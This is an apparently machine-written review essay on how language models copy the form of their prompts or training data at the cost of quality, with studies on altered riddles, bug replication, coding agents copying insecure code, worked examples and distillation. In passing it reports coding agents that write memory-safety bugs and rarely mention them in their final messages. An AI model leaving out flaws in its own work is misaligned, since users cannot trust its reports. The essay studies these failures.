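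Evidence from 2025 suggested that thinking might make recitation worse. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced ReasoningTrap, a set of 164 altered questions. Of these, 84 are competition maths problems from the American AIME exam and the MATH500 collection, each with an unusual condition added. The other 80 are simplified versions of ten classic puzzles. In one, the model is told that 12 coins are all identical and is asked which one is heavier.

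The researchers compared models with thinking on and off, or a reasoning model with the base model behind it, and sampled 16 answers to each question. These are the shares of correct answers without thinking and then with it:

| Model | Altered puzzles | Altered AIME problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% → 37.2% | 43.4% → 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% → 38.0% | 42.7% → 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 54.0% → 50.6% | 45.6% → 39.7% |
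| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% → 52.8% | 50.7% → 46.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% → 65.6% | 52.2% → 46.1% |

Misreading does not explain the drop in accuracy on the puzzles. Jang and colleagues used a language model to check whether the first 15 paragraphs of each answer's reasoning showed that the answering model had understood the question's conditions. Qwen3-32B, with thinking on, passed this check on 96% of its puzzle answers, but only 38% of those answers were correct. The model often noticed the change and then reasoned its way back to the original problem. In a version of Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle, for instance, the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never grows. A reasoning model changed this to "temporarily infertile" and produced the usual Fibonacci sequence. In other cases the models dismissed the odd condition as a typo or mistranslation, or followed only part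 of the instructions.

To see when models repeat the old solution, the researchers represented the meaning of each paragraph of reasoning numerically and compared it with the solutions to the original and altered questions. Accuracy hardly changed until about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution, then fell sharply. In wrong answers, this share grew as the reasoning went on, which fits the way later steps in a chain of thought build on earlier ones.

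The maths half of ReasoningTrap needs some caution. Jang and colleagues used language models to write and filter the altered problems before a person reviewed them, and three of the six maths samples in the paper have faulty answers. One asks for all real x such that (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2 and gives the answer as 3 or −1, but x = −1 makes the denominator zero. Another gives 1/36 as the smallest positive value of a fraction that can be as small as 1/84. The third asks for the least value of a + b when b only has to be greater than 1, so no least value exists. A careful model would lose marks on these problems, which may explain some of the thinking models' deficit. The puzzles are mostly cleaner, but the 80 questions cover only ten puzzles, so they provide less evidence than questions about 80 different puzzles would.

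Other results from the same year are more favorable to thinking. Giving o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, a higher effort setting raised its accuracy on the altered MATH500 problems from 26.5% to 38.5%. On the full set of 97 trivial puzzles from Malek and colleagues, o3 scored 74%, the best of any model, while GPT-4o, which doesn't think at length, scored 20%. In RoR-Bench, thinking made almost no difference. Long thinking seems to have given the models of 2025 more opportunity both to notice a change and to explain it away, with the balance depending on the model.

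### Warnings, examples and restatement

A model may answer the famous version because it treats the change as the user's mistake. If so, a warning should prevent the error. Yan and colleagues put a sentence before each problem saying that the problem contained no mistakes and that the model should follow its literal wording. The average gap in scores between original and altered problems shrank only from 52 points to 47. The warning also made some models pedantic, and they refused, for example, to judge whether a game was fair without a definition of fairness. With the warning, Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems fell from 82% to 44%.

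Jang and colleagues tried three similar hints on Qwen3-32B. The best one raised accuracy on the altered AIME problems from 29.6% to 42.7%, and accuracy on the originals went from 72.8% to 75.7%. They still judge that the old behaviour persisted, which is fair, since even with the hint the model scored 33 points lower on the altered problems.

Worked examples help about as much. When Yan and colleagues showed nine leading models the original problem with its solution, scores on the altered problem rose by 5 points on average, or by 12.5 when the prompt also included the warning. Showing the models five other altered problems with solutions raised scores by 10 points. On the unsolvable problems, the warning and one unsolvable example together raised GPT-4.5's score from 13% to 58%, but DeepSeek-R1's only from 3% to 11%. All of these remedies depend on someone knowing that the question might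 be unusual, and a user who pastes in a problem with an odd condition halfway down probably won't warn the model.

Cutting the thinking short is a worse tradeoff. Limiting Qwen3-32B to 2,000 thinking tokens raised its accuracy on the altered AIME problems from 29.6% to 51.5%, but lowered it on the original problems from 72.8% to 28.7%.

Jang and colleagues also propose automatically restating the problem, but report no results for it. This would presumably put the changed condition into the text the model is continuing, where it would be more likely to affect the answer. But their own measurements suggest that Qwen3-32B already took in the conditions of nearly every puzzle and abandoned them later. If so, one restatement at the start might not be enough, and the model might need to check its answer against the question at the end. Fascendini and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on altered riddles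 instead, but have not tried it either.

### Models from 2026 with thinking on

In a small study from June 2026, *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) gave probability problems to eight newer models, each with and without a chain of thought. One problem alters the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a dud, and switching to the last door wins the car two times out of three. In the new version, the doors hide a car and two sheep, and the contestant wants one particular sheep, which only the contestant can recognise. The host randomly opens one of the unchosen doors that hide a sheep, revealing the other sheep.

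The contestant should now stay, but several models answered "switch". If the first door hides the wanted sheep (probability 1/3), the host can only reveal the ordinary one. If it hides the car (also 1/3), the host reveals the ordinary sheep half the time. If it hides the ordinary sheep, the host would have revealed the wanted one, which didn't happen. Staying therefore wins with probability (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3.

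Avena and colleagues don't report which models those were. Across their 20 counterintuitive problems, turning thinking on clearly helped every model except Mistral Large 3. The average score was 0.59, and the best was 0.84, from GPT-5.4 with thinking on. When they disguised some classic paradoxes without changing the mathematics, scores fell by more than 20% on average, and the models that didn't think at length did worst. Twenty problems is a small set. The stronger models also sometimes recognised a disguised paradox, so models may rely on memory more than the fall suggests.

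None of these studies covers the models of late 2026. The closest result is from *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), which in November tested newer models on human-written puzzles. On a subset of 255 puzzles with hints, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 74.8% and Claude Opus 5.5, at medium reasoning effort, solved 66.1%. GPT-6.1 Sol did best on wordplay, riddles and rhymes, at 84% to 86%. But these puzzles were unaltered, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored even higher on real riddles while failing two thirds of their altered versions. The gains from GPT-4o to o3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 86%, make it likely that the newest models give stock answers less often than their predecessors did, but measuring the difference would require testing them on altered puzzles.

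## Copying the faults and manner of the prompt

In the altered riddles, the ill-fitting form came from the model's training data, but it can also come from the prompt. Language models tend to match the text before their answer, and this is usually harmless. A chatty question gets a chatty answer, and code that follows a project's naming habits is easier to maintain. The matching becomes stylistic replication when the model copies something that makes its answer worse, such as a mistake in the user's code.

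### Why flawed text leads to more flawed text

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token, whether or not the text is good. In the training data, buggy code is more likely than clean code to be followed by more bugs, so a model that continues buggy code with more bugs imitates its data well, as *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose careful programmers write 80% of the training code and get one line in 50 wrong, while careless programmers write the rest and get one line in five wrong. A random line has a 5.6% chance of containing a bug. But if the previous line has a bug, then by Bayes' rule the probability that a careless programmer is writing the code rises from 20% to 71%, and the chance of a bug in the next line rises to about 15%. A model that has learned these statistics will write buggy lines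 more than twice as often after a bug as it does on average, even if it can write correct ones.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that Codex, a model OpenAI fine-tuned on public code, wrote worse code after a prompt with subtle bugs than after a clean one, so it was not writing the best code it could. Larger versions did better on both kinds of prompt, but the gap widened.

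The OpenAI researchers doubted that the buggy prompts were too unfamiliar for Codex to handle, because public code is full of such mistakes. If they are right, the prompts closely resembled the training data, and the problem arose because the user wanted something better than a typical continuation, not because of a distribution shift in the usual sense.

### A bug in the prompt or a bug in memory

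Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, found that a model can do worse when given a faulty start to a solution than when given no start. They took short programming problems with the first lines of a solution already written and reversed one operator in those lines, such as changing a plus to a minus. CodeGen-2B, an open model for code, passed the tests 54.9% of the time with the original lines, 3.1% with the altered lines, and 9.3% with those lines removed.

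The drop in pass rate overstates the copying, because the model had to continue from the altered lines and couldn't correct them. In one problem, a function goes through a list of deposits and withdrawals and has to report whether the balance ever drops below zero. The altered line subtracts each amount from the balance, so the running total has the wrong sign. The function could still work by checking whether the total ever rises above zero, but the obvious check for a total below zero now fails. A model can therefore fail this test by writing sensible code. When Dinh and colleagues had another model rewrite the most suspicious line before CodeGen-2B continued, the pass rate rose to 24.9%, still less than half the rate on the original code.

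In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested models on 546 bugs that developers had fixed in open-source Java projects. They gave each model the code up to the faulty line, asked it to continue, and compared its next line with the buggy and corrected versions. GPT-4o exactly matched the corrected line in 151 cases and the buggy line in 152. GPT-4 reproduced the correct line 12% of the time on these bugs, but 30% of the time on ordinary lines with a similar structure.

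The prompt in this test stops before the bug, so the model can't have copied the bug from it. Guo and colleagues trace the repeated bugs to training data, so these bugs are more like the stock answers models give to altered riddles. They report in their abstract that 44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones, although the seven models' figures range from 15% to 83% and average 37%.

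Guo and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on newer bugs, from October 2021 to September 2023, which were less likely to be in its training data. It still wrote about as many buggy lines as correct ones, which they take as confirmation of their findings. But only 21% of its buggy lines were exact copies of the historical bug, down from 83% on the older set. This is roughly what we would expect if the exact copies came from memorized training data and the other errors did not.

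Some of the repeated bugs may have a simpler cause. In one example, GPT-3.5 was supposed to get a variable called iterator2 from an object called p2, but used p1, as the original programmer had. The line above probably got iterator1 from p1. If so, both the programmer and the model may have repeated that line, changing iterator1 to iterator2 but not p1 to p2.

Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, could check what was in the training data because they used small models trained on a public collection of code. For 67% of their pairs of one-line bugs and fixes, neither version appeared in the collection. The models reproduced buggy lines far more often than fixes. This tendency was stronger when the bug had been in the training data, and having the fix there helped only slightly. Exposure to a bug therefore seems to strengthen a preference that has other causes,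 one of which may be that the buggy line is often the more obvious continuation.

### Coding agents and the code around them

*Comment Traps* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of the prompt by keeping the coding task the same and changing only the comments, which a computer ignores when it runs a program. The researchers removed a defective passage from each of 1,000 Python files, pasted it back nearby as a comment, and had the coding assistants Copilot and Cursor fill the gap using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The assistants wrote more defective code than they did with no comment or with a random piece of commented-out code. This happened even when half of the pasted passage was missing, so they were not just copying it character by character. Instructions to ignore the defective comment reduced the defects by at most 21.84%. Some reliance on a commented-out passage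 beside a gap is reasonable, because it is often an earlier draft of what belongs there.

Code that is correct in one project can also be wrong in another. *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026) tests whether models can adapt borrowed code that doesn't fit its new project. GPT-4o passed 53% of the tasks when it had to adapt the borrowed code and 69% when it wrote the missing code from scratch. DeepSeek-V3 passed 53% and 71%.

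Those models date from 2024. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (November 2026), Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested current coding agents, which search a project, edit its files and run its code. They chose 20 places in five C and C++ projects where developers had once fixed a memory-safety bug, a fault that lets a program read or write memory it should not. They removed the code at each place, described what it should do and asked the agent to write it.

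The researchers prepared two versions of each project, one in which similar code elsewhere in the project was safe and one in which it was unsafe. In one task, for example, they added or removed a check that data fits in the space reserved for it. They ran the finished program on an input known to trigger the original bug.

All five agents wrote safe code less often when the similar code was unsafe. The average gap was 35.4 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest, with 91% safe answers in safe surroundings and 42% in unsafe ones. Extra instructions changed the gap but did not close it:

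| Instruction added to the task | Gap between safe and unsafe surroundings, across agents |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the project's structure and code style | 39 to 55 points |
| Be careful with existing code, or follow good security practice | 11 to 32 points |

The agents copied more of a project's faults when asked to follow its style. A programmer who makes this request wants consistent names and layout, but the agents don't seem to separate a project's style from its mistakes very well.

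Sun and colleagues also had three of the agents build 96 small web applications in folders next to finished ones. Insecure neighbours lowered the share of correct and secure applications by 3.4 points compared with no neighbours, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4. These effects are much smaller, probably because the agents didn't need the neighbouring code to do the task. Compared with an instruction to follow the neighbours' style, warnings to be careful reduced both the harm from insecure neighbours and the benefit of secure ones. This suggests the warnings made agents rely less on existing code in general, without helping them tell good code from bad.

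When the neighbours' flaws didn't apply to the new application, they had only small and inconsistent effects, even though the agents had instructions to follow the neighbours' style. This counts against the simple explanation that a model matches the overall quality of its prompt. If the agents had been continuing the work of a generally careless programmer, as in the calculation with careful and careless authors, any kind of flaw should have made their code worse. It seems more likely that they used particular pieces of code as templates. The calculation may still describe models like Codex, which had much less training beyond text prediction.

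The agents often had the knowledge to avoid the bug. When Sun and colleagues asked three of them to review their own unsafe code, the agents identified the specific bug in 64% to 76% of cases. When asked why they had written the code that way, they cited similar unsafe code elsewhere in the project in 75% to 79% of cases. These explanations may be justifications after the fact, but they are consistent with the experiment, which changed only the similar code. The failure is therefore better described as stylistic replication than as a reasoning error. The bug can also be hard for users to notice, because GPT-6 Astra never mentioned it in its final message and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in only 11.8% of cases.

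The 35-point gap can't be generalised far, because the researchers chose places that had similar code elsewhere in the project, where copying is easiest, and each test looked for only one known bug. Still, training on instructions and longer reasoning haven't removed the problem. A general reminder about security raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to 100% when the surrounding code was safe, but only to 68% when it was unsafe. In Guo and colleagues' test, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the corrected line 76 times and the old bug 65 times. A separate review of the finished code seems more promising, because the agents often recognised their own bugs, but Sun and colleagues didn't test whether the agents would then fix them.

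### Copying from worked examples

Users put worked examples in a prompt so that the model will imitate them. This was once a standard way to improve answers, but it can worsen the answers of reasoning models. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters on AIME 2025 and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Before each question, they placed up to three similar problems with detailed solutions.

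On AIME, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three examples lowered it by up to 35. The losses on GPQA were smaller, at 4 to 8 points with three examples. Two of the models had been distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that developers fine-tuned these smaller models on the stronger model's solutions. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote the examples, so the style was not new to the distilled models, but the accuracy of these two models still fell.

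Wang and colleagues give two explanations. When an example shares many words with the question, the model may treat them as the same problem and copy steps from the example. It may also fail to identify the useful idea in an example and apply it. But the example solutions for AIME averaged about 6,100 tokens, so three of them could fill more than half of the 32,000 tokens available to the model. Some of the loss may therefore come from long prompts and a lack of room to work, so the argument that models copy depends mostly on individual answers.

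In the main illustration, the model must count the eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. A number divisible by 22 has an even last digit, and the sum of its digits in odd positions differs from the sum in even positions by a multiple of 11. The worked example also used the digits 1 to 8, but the goal was to make two four-digit numbers as close together as possible. Its solution split the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. The model then declared that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18.

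The borrowed step is correct, although Wang and colleagues present it as one that doesn't apply. The digits 1 to 8 add up to 36, so the difference between the two sums is even and must be 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would require sums of 29 and 7, but four different digits add up to at least 10, so both sums must be 18. The model seems to have copied this true statement without the argument for it. Its reasoning error was to leave out the condition that the last digit be even. Without that condition, the count comes to 4,608, twice the correct answer of 2,304.

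The harm is clearer in another of their cases, where eight people choose from 16 chairs in a row and nobody may have a neighbour on both sides. The worked example dealt with adjacent pairs, and the model changed the rule to forbid any two people from sitting next to each other. There are 2,907 ways to choose the chairs under the real rule and only nine under the changed one. Wang and colleagues classify this as a failure to transfer the example's method. It also fits the definition of stylistic replication, since the model seems to have kept the example's pairs when the question was about groups of three.

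Removing the examples before the model writes its final answer recovered some but not all of the lost accuracy. A longer procedure did better. The model compares the example problem with the new one, notes which ideas might carry over, and then solves the new problem without seeing the example's solution. With several rounds of self-correction, this raised a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME from 50% without examples to 60%. However, taking the most common of 32 answers, without examples, gave 62%. The procedure prevents much of the harm from copying, but the examples may have added little that repeated attempts would not.

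### A question in another dialect

If models match the manner of a prompt, a user who writes in a less prestigious dialect might get a worse answer. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) tested models including GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B on questions in standard American English and on the same questions in other dialects, which follow consistent rules, unlike random typos. On questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English, accuracy in Singaporean English and African American English fell by 5 to 16 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and by 7 to 20 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many school and professional subjects.

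These figures probably overstate the effect of dialect because they cover only questions the model had already answered correctly. Its score could not improve on a second version, and some of its correct answers will have been lucky guesses. Across all the questions, scores still dropped on average, but by less. The models are also small by current standards and do not reason at length before answering, so the results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

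The drops don't show that the models were matching the users' manner, either. Yes-or-no and multiple-choice answers leave almost no room for style to change. When models write freely, they tend to default to standard American English, according to earlier studies reviewed in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026). Their attempts at African American English often contain grammatical mistakes and stereotypes.

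Unfamiliar wording is a more likely cause. Accuracy fell most on Singaporean English, which also had the largest rise in perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. If unfamiliar wording is the cause, the drop in accuracy is an effect of distribution shift.

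## Learning the look of good answers in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on examples changes a model's parameters, so it affects every later answer, whereas worked examples in a prompt affect only the answer that follows them. Like worked examples, fine-tuning can cause stylistic replication if the model learns how good answers look without learning what makes them good.

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to make each token of an example answer more probable given the tokens before it. The usual loss is the sum of −log p over the answer's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. The gradient on that token's score has magnitude 1 − p, so training strongly raises the scores of surprising tokens and barely changes those of expected ones. The loss gives a filler word the same weight as a step on which the whole answer depends.

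We should expect fine-tuning to teach a model the form of good answers first and the methods behind them later, if at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer fine-tunes a model on 1,000 chatbot answers. Of these, 800 open with a short overview and continue with a numbered list, and one gives the year a certain bridge opened. Hundreds of examples train the model to write an overview and a list, in response to questions that otherwise have little in common, so it learns to use this format after almost any question. Only one example trains it to give the year. Methods fall between these cases. If 50 answers do long division, the procedure recurs but the numbers change, so the model has to learn what the 50 have in common.

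### ChatGPT's manner without its knowledge

In 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this claim by fine-tuning GPT-2 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. In a blind comparison on 255 new prompts, 71 crowd workers rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

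The researchers also measured how closely the style matched. The last column shows how closely two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt match each other, a rough upper limit for any imitation.

| Measure | LLaMA before | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | ChatGPT against itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
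| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The models picked up the tone almost immediately and most of the layout soon after, but their knowledge did not improve. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about topics in Wikipedia, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA's score fell from 17% to 10% after imitation training, and the 13-billion version's fell from 20% to 15%. ChatGPT scored 31%. Scores on a multiple-choice exam and a coding test did not improve either.

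One prompt asked how actor-critic algorithms, a family of methods for learning by trial and error, improve on an older algorithm called REINFORCE. The best imitation model produced an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, much as ChatGPT did. But its answer said that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when the standard algorithm has no critic. The layout suited the question, but the answer sounded more certain than the model's grasp of the subject justified. Crowd workers without expertise could easily miss the error, and GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as theirs.

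The fall on Natural Questions may overstate the harm from fine-tuning. The benchmark counts an answer as correct only if it matches a short reference answer, so a model that has learned to chat may lose credit for giving the right answer in a full sentence. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the fall to a tension between the conversational training data and the benchmark.

Their other experiment on this benchmark suggests the same thing. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, and fine-tuning on these raised the two LLaMA models' scores to 22% and 27%. They present this as evidence that imitating ChatGPT on one narrow task works better than imitating it broadly. But the 6,000 examples probably contained few of the facts in the test, so much of the gain may have come from learning to give short answers from knowledge the models already had.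 In that case, copying the form of the answers did bring out an existing ability.

### Long answers and invented facts

Copying a confident tone may do little harm on subjects the model has learned, but copying length is riskier because the model has to produce more content. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 on LIMA, a set of about 1,000 long and detailed answers, many of them from online forums. The model's answers also became long and detailed, but they often began accurately and then continued with invented details once they went beyond what the model had learned.

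To check the cause, the researchers had GPT-4 cut the training answers down to their essentials, then fine-tuned the model again. The new version made up less and scored higher for factual accuracy and helpfulness, though its answers had less depth. The longer style sometimes produced better answers on subjects the model knew well.

Gudibande and colleagues discuss a related mechanism. If an example answer contains a fact the model doesn't know, the model is unlikely to learn the fact from a single example. But the training does reinforce stating something specific at that point in an answer, which trains the model to guess.

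Ghosh and colleagues also examined which words fine-tuning changes by checking how highly the original model ranked each token of a fine-tuned model's answer in the same place. They compared ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts all the parameters, with LoRA, which trains far fewer. With LoRA, most of the change fell in the first 5% of each sentence and affected words such as "However" and "typically". The rest of the answer was close to what the original model would have written, and training on 326 times as many examples made no significant difference. We would expect this if fine-tuning teaches recurring forms first.

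Full fine-tuning changed words throughout the answer, and many of them came from the training examples. Human experts marked false or unhelpful phrases in the answers and linked 87% of 1,000 such phrases from fully fine-tuned models to a training example about a similar concept, but only 13.9% of 500 phrases from models trained with LoRA. When asked what causes the northern lights, one fully fine-tuned model described where to see them, because its training data contained an answer about that. This is the same failure as giving the stock answer to an altered riddle, except that here the stock answer came from fine-tuning.

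The 87% figure depends on the experts' judgement. Ghosh and colleagues describe the links as causal, but a keyword from an invented answer had only a 61.6% chance of appearing in its supposed source. They also warn that their findings may not hold for data that teaches step-by-step mathematics, which became the main data used for imitation in 2025.

### Copied chains of thought

DeepSeek-R1 made its reasoning visible, so other developers could fine-tune small models on its full chains of thought as well as its answers. These chains are long, and in them the model often writes "Wait" or "Alternatively" before checking a result or trying another approach.

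*Marco-o1 v2* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "formalistic long-time thinking" for a small model copying this manner without the logic behind it. In one example, a distilled model had to find the probability that five men and nine women, spaced evenly around a circle, stand so that every man is opposite a woman. Each man must take one end of a different diameter, which happens in 672 of 2,002 arrangements, or 48/143. The model started with a sensible count, wrote "Wait", and then repeated the same few words until it reached its output limit.

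Another of their models had to translate a one-line Chinese greeting. It wrote at least two usable translations, continued with "Wait" and "Alternatively", and never gave a final answer. This is stylistic replication, because the model applied a habit of doubt that helps with hard problems to a greeting that didn't need it.

Yin and colleagues also fine-tuned four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on Sky-T1, a set of solutions distilled from the reasoning model QwQ. All four did worse on nearly every test. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 47.0% to 44.0% on the MATH competition problems and from 10.0% to 2.0% on Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks. Its score for following instructions in English fell from 76.2% to 31.6%.

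It is less clear how much of this loss came from endless thinking. *Marco-o1 v2* reports rates of unfinished answers for models trained on a different dataset, which Yin and colleagues built. After fine-tuning on this dataset, Llama-3.1-8B left only 1.8% of Blocksworld problems unanswered. The share rose to 93.6% after a further training stage that rewarded preferred answers over rejected ones. That stage can evidently cause endless thinking even when fine-tuning on long solutions has not.

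Their own dataset improved the small models that Sky-T1 had harmed, and raised Llama-3.1-8B to 51.4% on MATH. The dataset also contains stock phrases of doubt, such as "Wait! something is wrong". But the basic procedure inserts the phrase after an automatic check finds a wrong answer, and a different model then corrects it. In this data, doubt is therefore followed by the correction of a real mistake, which may be why the models learned something more useful than the phrase.

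### Longer chains, poorly matched to difficulty

A good reasoner should spend more effort on harder problems. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether distilled models do this. The first idiom in the title refers to someone who tries to copy how people walk in the city of Handan, fails, and forgets their own way of walking. The researchers gave 14 models reasoning tasks such as arithmetic, syllogisms and everyday causal judgements, and compared the length of each model's working with the time people took on the same problems.

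| Models | Correlation with human response times | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 0.64 | 97.2% |
| Six models before distillation | 0.53 | 85.7% |
| The same six after distillation from R1 | 0.34 | 90.0% |

After distillation, the models' effort matched human difficulty less closely than before. Hu and colleagues attribute this to supervised fine-tuning, which trained the students to reproduce every token of the teacher's reasoning chain with equal weight, whether it was filler or a key step in the solution. The teacher had learned through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, so long chains persisted only if they helped reach them.

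The distilled models did, however, get more answers right, with the largest gain on syllogisms, from 83.9% to 96.4%. People's response times are also an imperfect standard for a model, because different problems may be hard for it. The result is good evidence that the distilled models didn't learn when to think longer, but weaker evidence that they didn't learn to reason.

Hu and colleagues go further and propose a "Linear Inflation Law", under which distillation multiplies a model's tokens per correct answer by about 2.44 regardless of problem complexity. They derive the law from a ratio of average length to accuracy. These averages can show that distilled models write more, but not that a model lengthens its answers to easy and hard problems by the same proportion.

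### What the examples have to contain

Some distilled models solve more problems after fine-tuning, so they learn more than the manner of reasoning. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 of R1's solutions. The fine-tuned model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 16.7% to 56.7%.

To find out which part of the examples mattered, they took 4,618 correct solutions by QwQ, damaged them in different ways, and trained a separate model on each version. These are the average scores on four maths benchmarks:

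| Training examples | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions that reach a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Steps in random order | 56.1% |
| Steps replaced with steps from other solutions | 44.5% |

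Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters and the content of individual steps has little effect. The evidence on structure is strong. Shuffling the steps wiped out the gain, even though it kept every sentence and every "Wait". Over 92% of the answers from the model trained on shuffled steps began with a word such as "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. Models trained on steps from other solutions sometimes announced a "Case 2" without a Case 1. A model trained on solutions with two thirds of the steps deleted copied only the look of reasoning. It wrote nine times as much as the original model and used 45 times as many of the typical reasoning words, but it scored 53.5%, below the original.

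The evidence that content hardly matters is weaker. If 70% of the digits are random, the right digit still appears about 37% of the time, including random digits that happen to be correct, while each wrong digit appears about 7% of the time. A model that learns these odds can still favour the correct digit. When every digit is random, the right one is no more common than the others, and the score collapses. Similarly, a solution that ends in a wrong answer may consist mostly of valid steps. The model could also already do arithmetic, so the examples only had to avoid destroying that ability.

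The benchmarks are also small. The AIME set has 30 questions, so its ten-point gap between training on correct and on wrong solutions amounts to three questions. Differences of two or three points in the averages mean little, but the losses from shuffled and borrowed steps are too large to dismiss for this reason.

Sky-T1 comes from the same project as this paper, so the data that harmed small models in Yin and colleagues' test resembles data that helped a 32-billion-parameter model. A finding by Li and colleagues may explain the difference. Fine-tuning raised a model's score about as much as letting the original model try each problem 2 to 16 times and keeping the best answer. Llama-3.1-8B solved under 10% of OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, even with eight tries at each, and fine-tuning barely helped it.

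### Learning from logic puzzles

Model size isn't the only factor, because simpler examples can help a small model. *Warm Up Before You Train* (Shrestha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used only puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In one, Lucas says that Emily is a knight or a knave. This must be true, so Lucas is a knight, and the other two characters' statements are then also true. QwQ's chain of thought reaches this conclusion about Lucas, continues with "Wait, let me think again", and repeats the argument.

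The researchers fine-tuned several models on 4,500 such solutions without removing the wrong ones. The puzzles contain no school mathematics, programming or general knowledge, yet Qwen2.5-3B improved on all three:

| Test | Before | After training on puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 43.8% | 54.0% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 32.5% | 47.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in 14 fields) | 29.2% | 38.2% |

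The 14-billion-parameter version's score on MATH rose from 55.6% to 77.4%. The transfer has limits, since a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics gained 24 points on MATH but lost about three points on programming.

As a control, Shrestha and colleagues trained the 3B model on short solutions to the same puzzles, written by a model that doesn't reason at length. The 3B model's MATH score fell to 11%, presumably because it had learned to answer everything like a puzzle, which is a form of stylistic replication. The control changed the teacher and the length of the solutions as well as the checking and backtracking, so we can't tell which of these mattered. But it does show that training on logic puzzles doesn't always help.

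### Old skills and new ones

The puzzle solutions can't have taught Qwen2.5-3B any algebra, so its gain on MATH must come from better use of what it already knew. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, separate the two kinds of gain. They measure accuracy, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, and capability, the chance of solving it at least once in k attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

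1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. A model can become more accurate without becoming more capable if it gets more reliable on problems it could sometimes solve but loses the ability to solve others.

To teach reasoning style without new knowledge, Kim and colleagues kept only the training problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had solved at least once in 256 attempts, and fine-tuned it on QwQ's solutions to those problems. Its accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 60% to 68%, but the original model overtook it when both were given more attempts per problem. Of the 18 problems that the original had solved one to four times in 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model failed seven every time. Some of these losses are due to chance, since a problem with a success rate of 1 in 256 has about a 37% chance of going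 unsolved in another 256 attempts.

DeepSeek's distilled version of the same model did gain capability. It solved 70.0% of the 2025 AIME problems at least once, against 56.7% for the original, and lost the ability to solve only two of the 18 hard MATH problems. Kim and colleagues attribute this to new mathematical knowledge in DeepSeek's training data. That is plausible but not proven, because DeepSeek used up to 800,000 answers from R1 while Kim and colleagues used at most 30,000, so the difference could come partly from the amount of training data.

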